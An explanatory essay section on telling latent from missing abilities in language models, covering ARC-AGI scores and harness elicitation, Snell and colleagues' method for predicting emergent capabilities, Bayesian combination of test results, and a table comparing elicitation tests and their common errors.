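ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. Reasoning models at first scored only a few per cent. Late that year, ARC Prize verified that a harness which repeatedly revised its answers had raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at nearly 40 times the cost. This gain was mostly elicitation, because the model's weights stayed the same. A newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then scored 77% without the harness.

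High scores on a famous test may also reflect training aimed at that test. A commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* argued that once forecasters treat a benchmark as important, laboratories target it and its scores stop indicating general ability. As support, the commenter cited the models' trouble with each new version of ARC. The post's author replied that the later versions are harder and that models learn whole categories of problem, not single benchmarks. Scores on unfamiliar tasks that nobody had singled out would be better evidence for either view. The post, written in July 2026, listed spatial reasoning as one of the largest gaps and cited a score below 10% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra had far exceeded that score in either harness.

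### Predicting an ability before it appears

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when future models would first beat chance at a task, using only models that still performed at about chance. They had noticed that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models beat chance, and that fine-tuning on more examples extends this to even weaker models. They measured this effect with different amounts of data, then extrapolated to models given only a few examples in the prompt.

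They describe a model's score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, which falls as models improve, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A sets how steeply the score rises. E is the loss at which the score begins to rise. It depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fitted both equations to results from fine-tuned models, then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. They made their predictions from versions of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion weights, saved at different points in training, and checked them against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks the predicted E was within 0.1 nats of the true value. (A nat is a unit of loss equal to about 1.44 bits.)

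The method can't predict very far ahead. It worked up to 4.3 times the training compute in advance for multiple-choice exams and 3.9 times for grade-school maths, but only 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for common-sense questions. If training compute grows about threefold a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, that gives seven to fifteen months of warning.

An error of 0.1 nats can also be large in practice. Snell and colleagues predicted that Llama 2 models would start to solve a difficult set of programming problems about 0.15 nats beyond the version with 70 billion weights. They estimated this would take a model with roughly 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion). They couldn't check the prediction because that would have required a much larger model trained on the same data.

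They also left open whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up the learning of a new one. A forecast can be right in either case, so the method is useful to people who care more about when an ability will appear than about whether it was already latent. Later work offers ways to investigate the question, such as measuring excess description length, where a low value would point to latent ability. In Qu's experiment with digit strings, counting rare successes before reinforcement learning would have predicted which model improved. Forecasts for agents mostly extend past trends instead, and they can go wrong quickly, as Cotra's did in early 2026.

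### Combining the evidence

No single test is reliable enough to settle a dispute, but each result should change how likely a latent ability seems. Suppose an ability is equally likely to be latent or missing, and a test gives a positive result for 90% of latent abilities and 20% of missing ones. Out of 200 limitations, 100 of each kind, the test will produce 90 correct positives and 20 false ones. After a positive result, the chance that the ability is latent is 90/110, or about 82%. The negative results will include 10 latent abilities and 80 missing ones, so after a negative result the chance is 10/90, or about 11%.

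The same calculation is quicker with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of a latent ability by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and a negative one by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. After a positive result, someone who gave a latent ability a 50% chance beforehand should raise that to 82%, but someone who gave it 10% should raise that only to 33%. Two people who agree on how reliable a test is can therefore still disagree about whether the model has the ability.

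A positive result from a second, independent test with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 4.5 again, raising the chance from 82% to 95%. But tests often fail for the same reason. If a benchmark's answers are easy to guess, for example, lucky guesses could produce a positive result both from repeated sampling and from a new harness. If the second test also comes out positive in 80% of the cases where the first positive was false, and in 90% of the cases where it was correct, it multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, and the chance rises from 82% to about 84%. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the chance stays at 82%.

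Negative results can share a cause as well. Fine-tuning on a weak model's solutions may fail because the solutions are bad, and trying ten different learning rates won't change that. In the Apple experiments, the model still had to write out every move without help, both when it was given the procedure and when the randomness was removed. If accumulated errors were the obstacle, both attempts would fail for that reason, and together they would be little better evidence of a missing ability than one alone. An evaluator should therefore choose a next test that removes an obstacle the last one left in place.

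The error rates are usually guesses, since even the password-lock experiments mainly measured how often fine-tuning recovers a complete skill. In many real limitations, the capability is also partly latent and partly missing, so it makes more sense to estimate how much of the gap a given intervention would close.

| Test | What a positive result suggests | What a negative result suggests | Commonest error |
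|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The model can reach the answer but does so unreliably | The success rate is very low, or the solution needs several unlikely steps | Counting lucky guesses as ability |
| Light fine-tuning | The model had most of the skill, if the examples covered only part of it | The skill is missing, if the examples were good | Using poor examples |
| Token probabilities and probes | The model holds the relevant information | The information is absent or hard to read | Crediting the model with what the probe learned |
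| Steering | The model can do the task when pushed towards it | Little, unless other methods fail too | Giving up after one bad direction |
| Changing the harness | The old harness held the model back | The obstacle lies elsewhere | Crediting the model with the harness's work |
| Supplying correct earlier steps | The model can do the later step, and its failure began earlier | The later step is itself a problem | Assuming that the earlier failure is easy to fix |
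| Fine-tuning weaker models and extrapolating | Somewhat larger models will probably show the ability | The ability is probably not close | Treating a forecast as proof that today's model has the ability |
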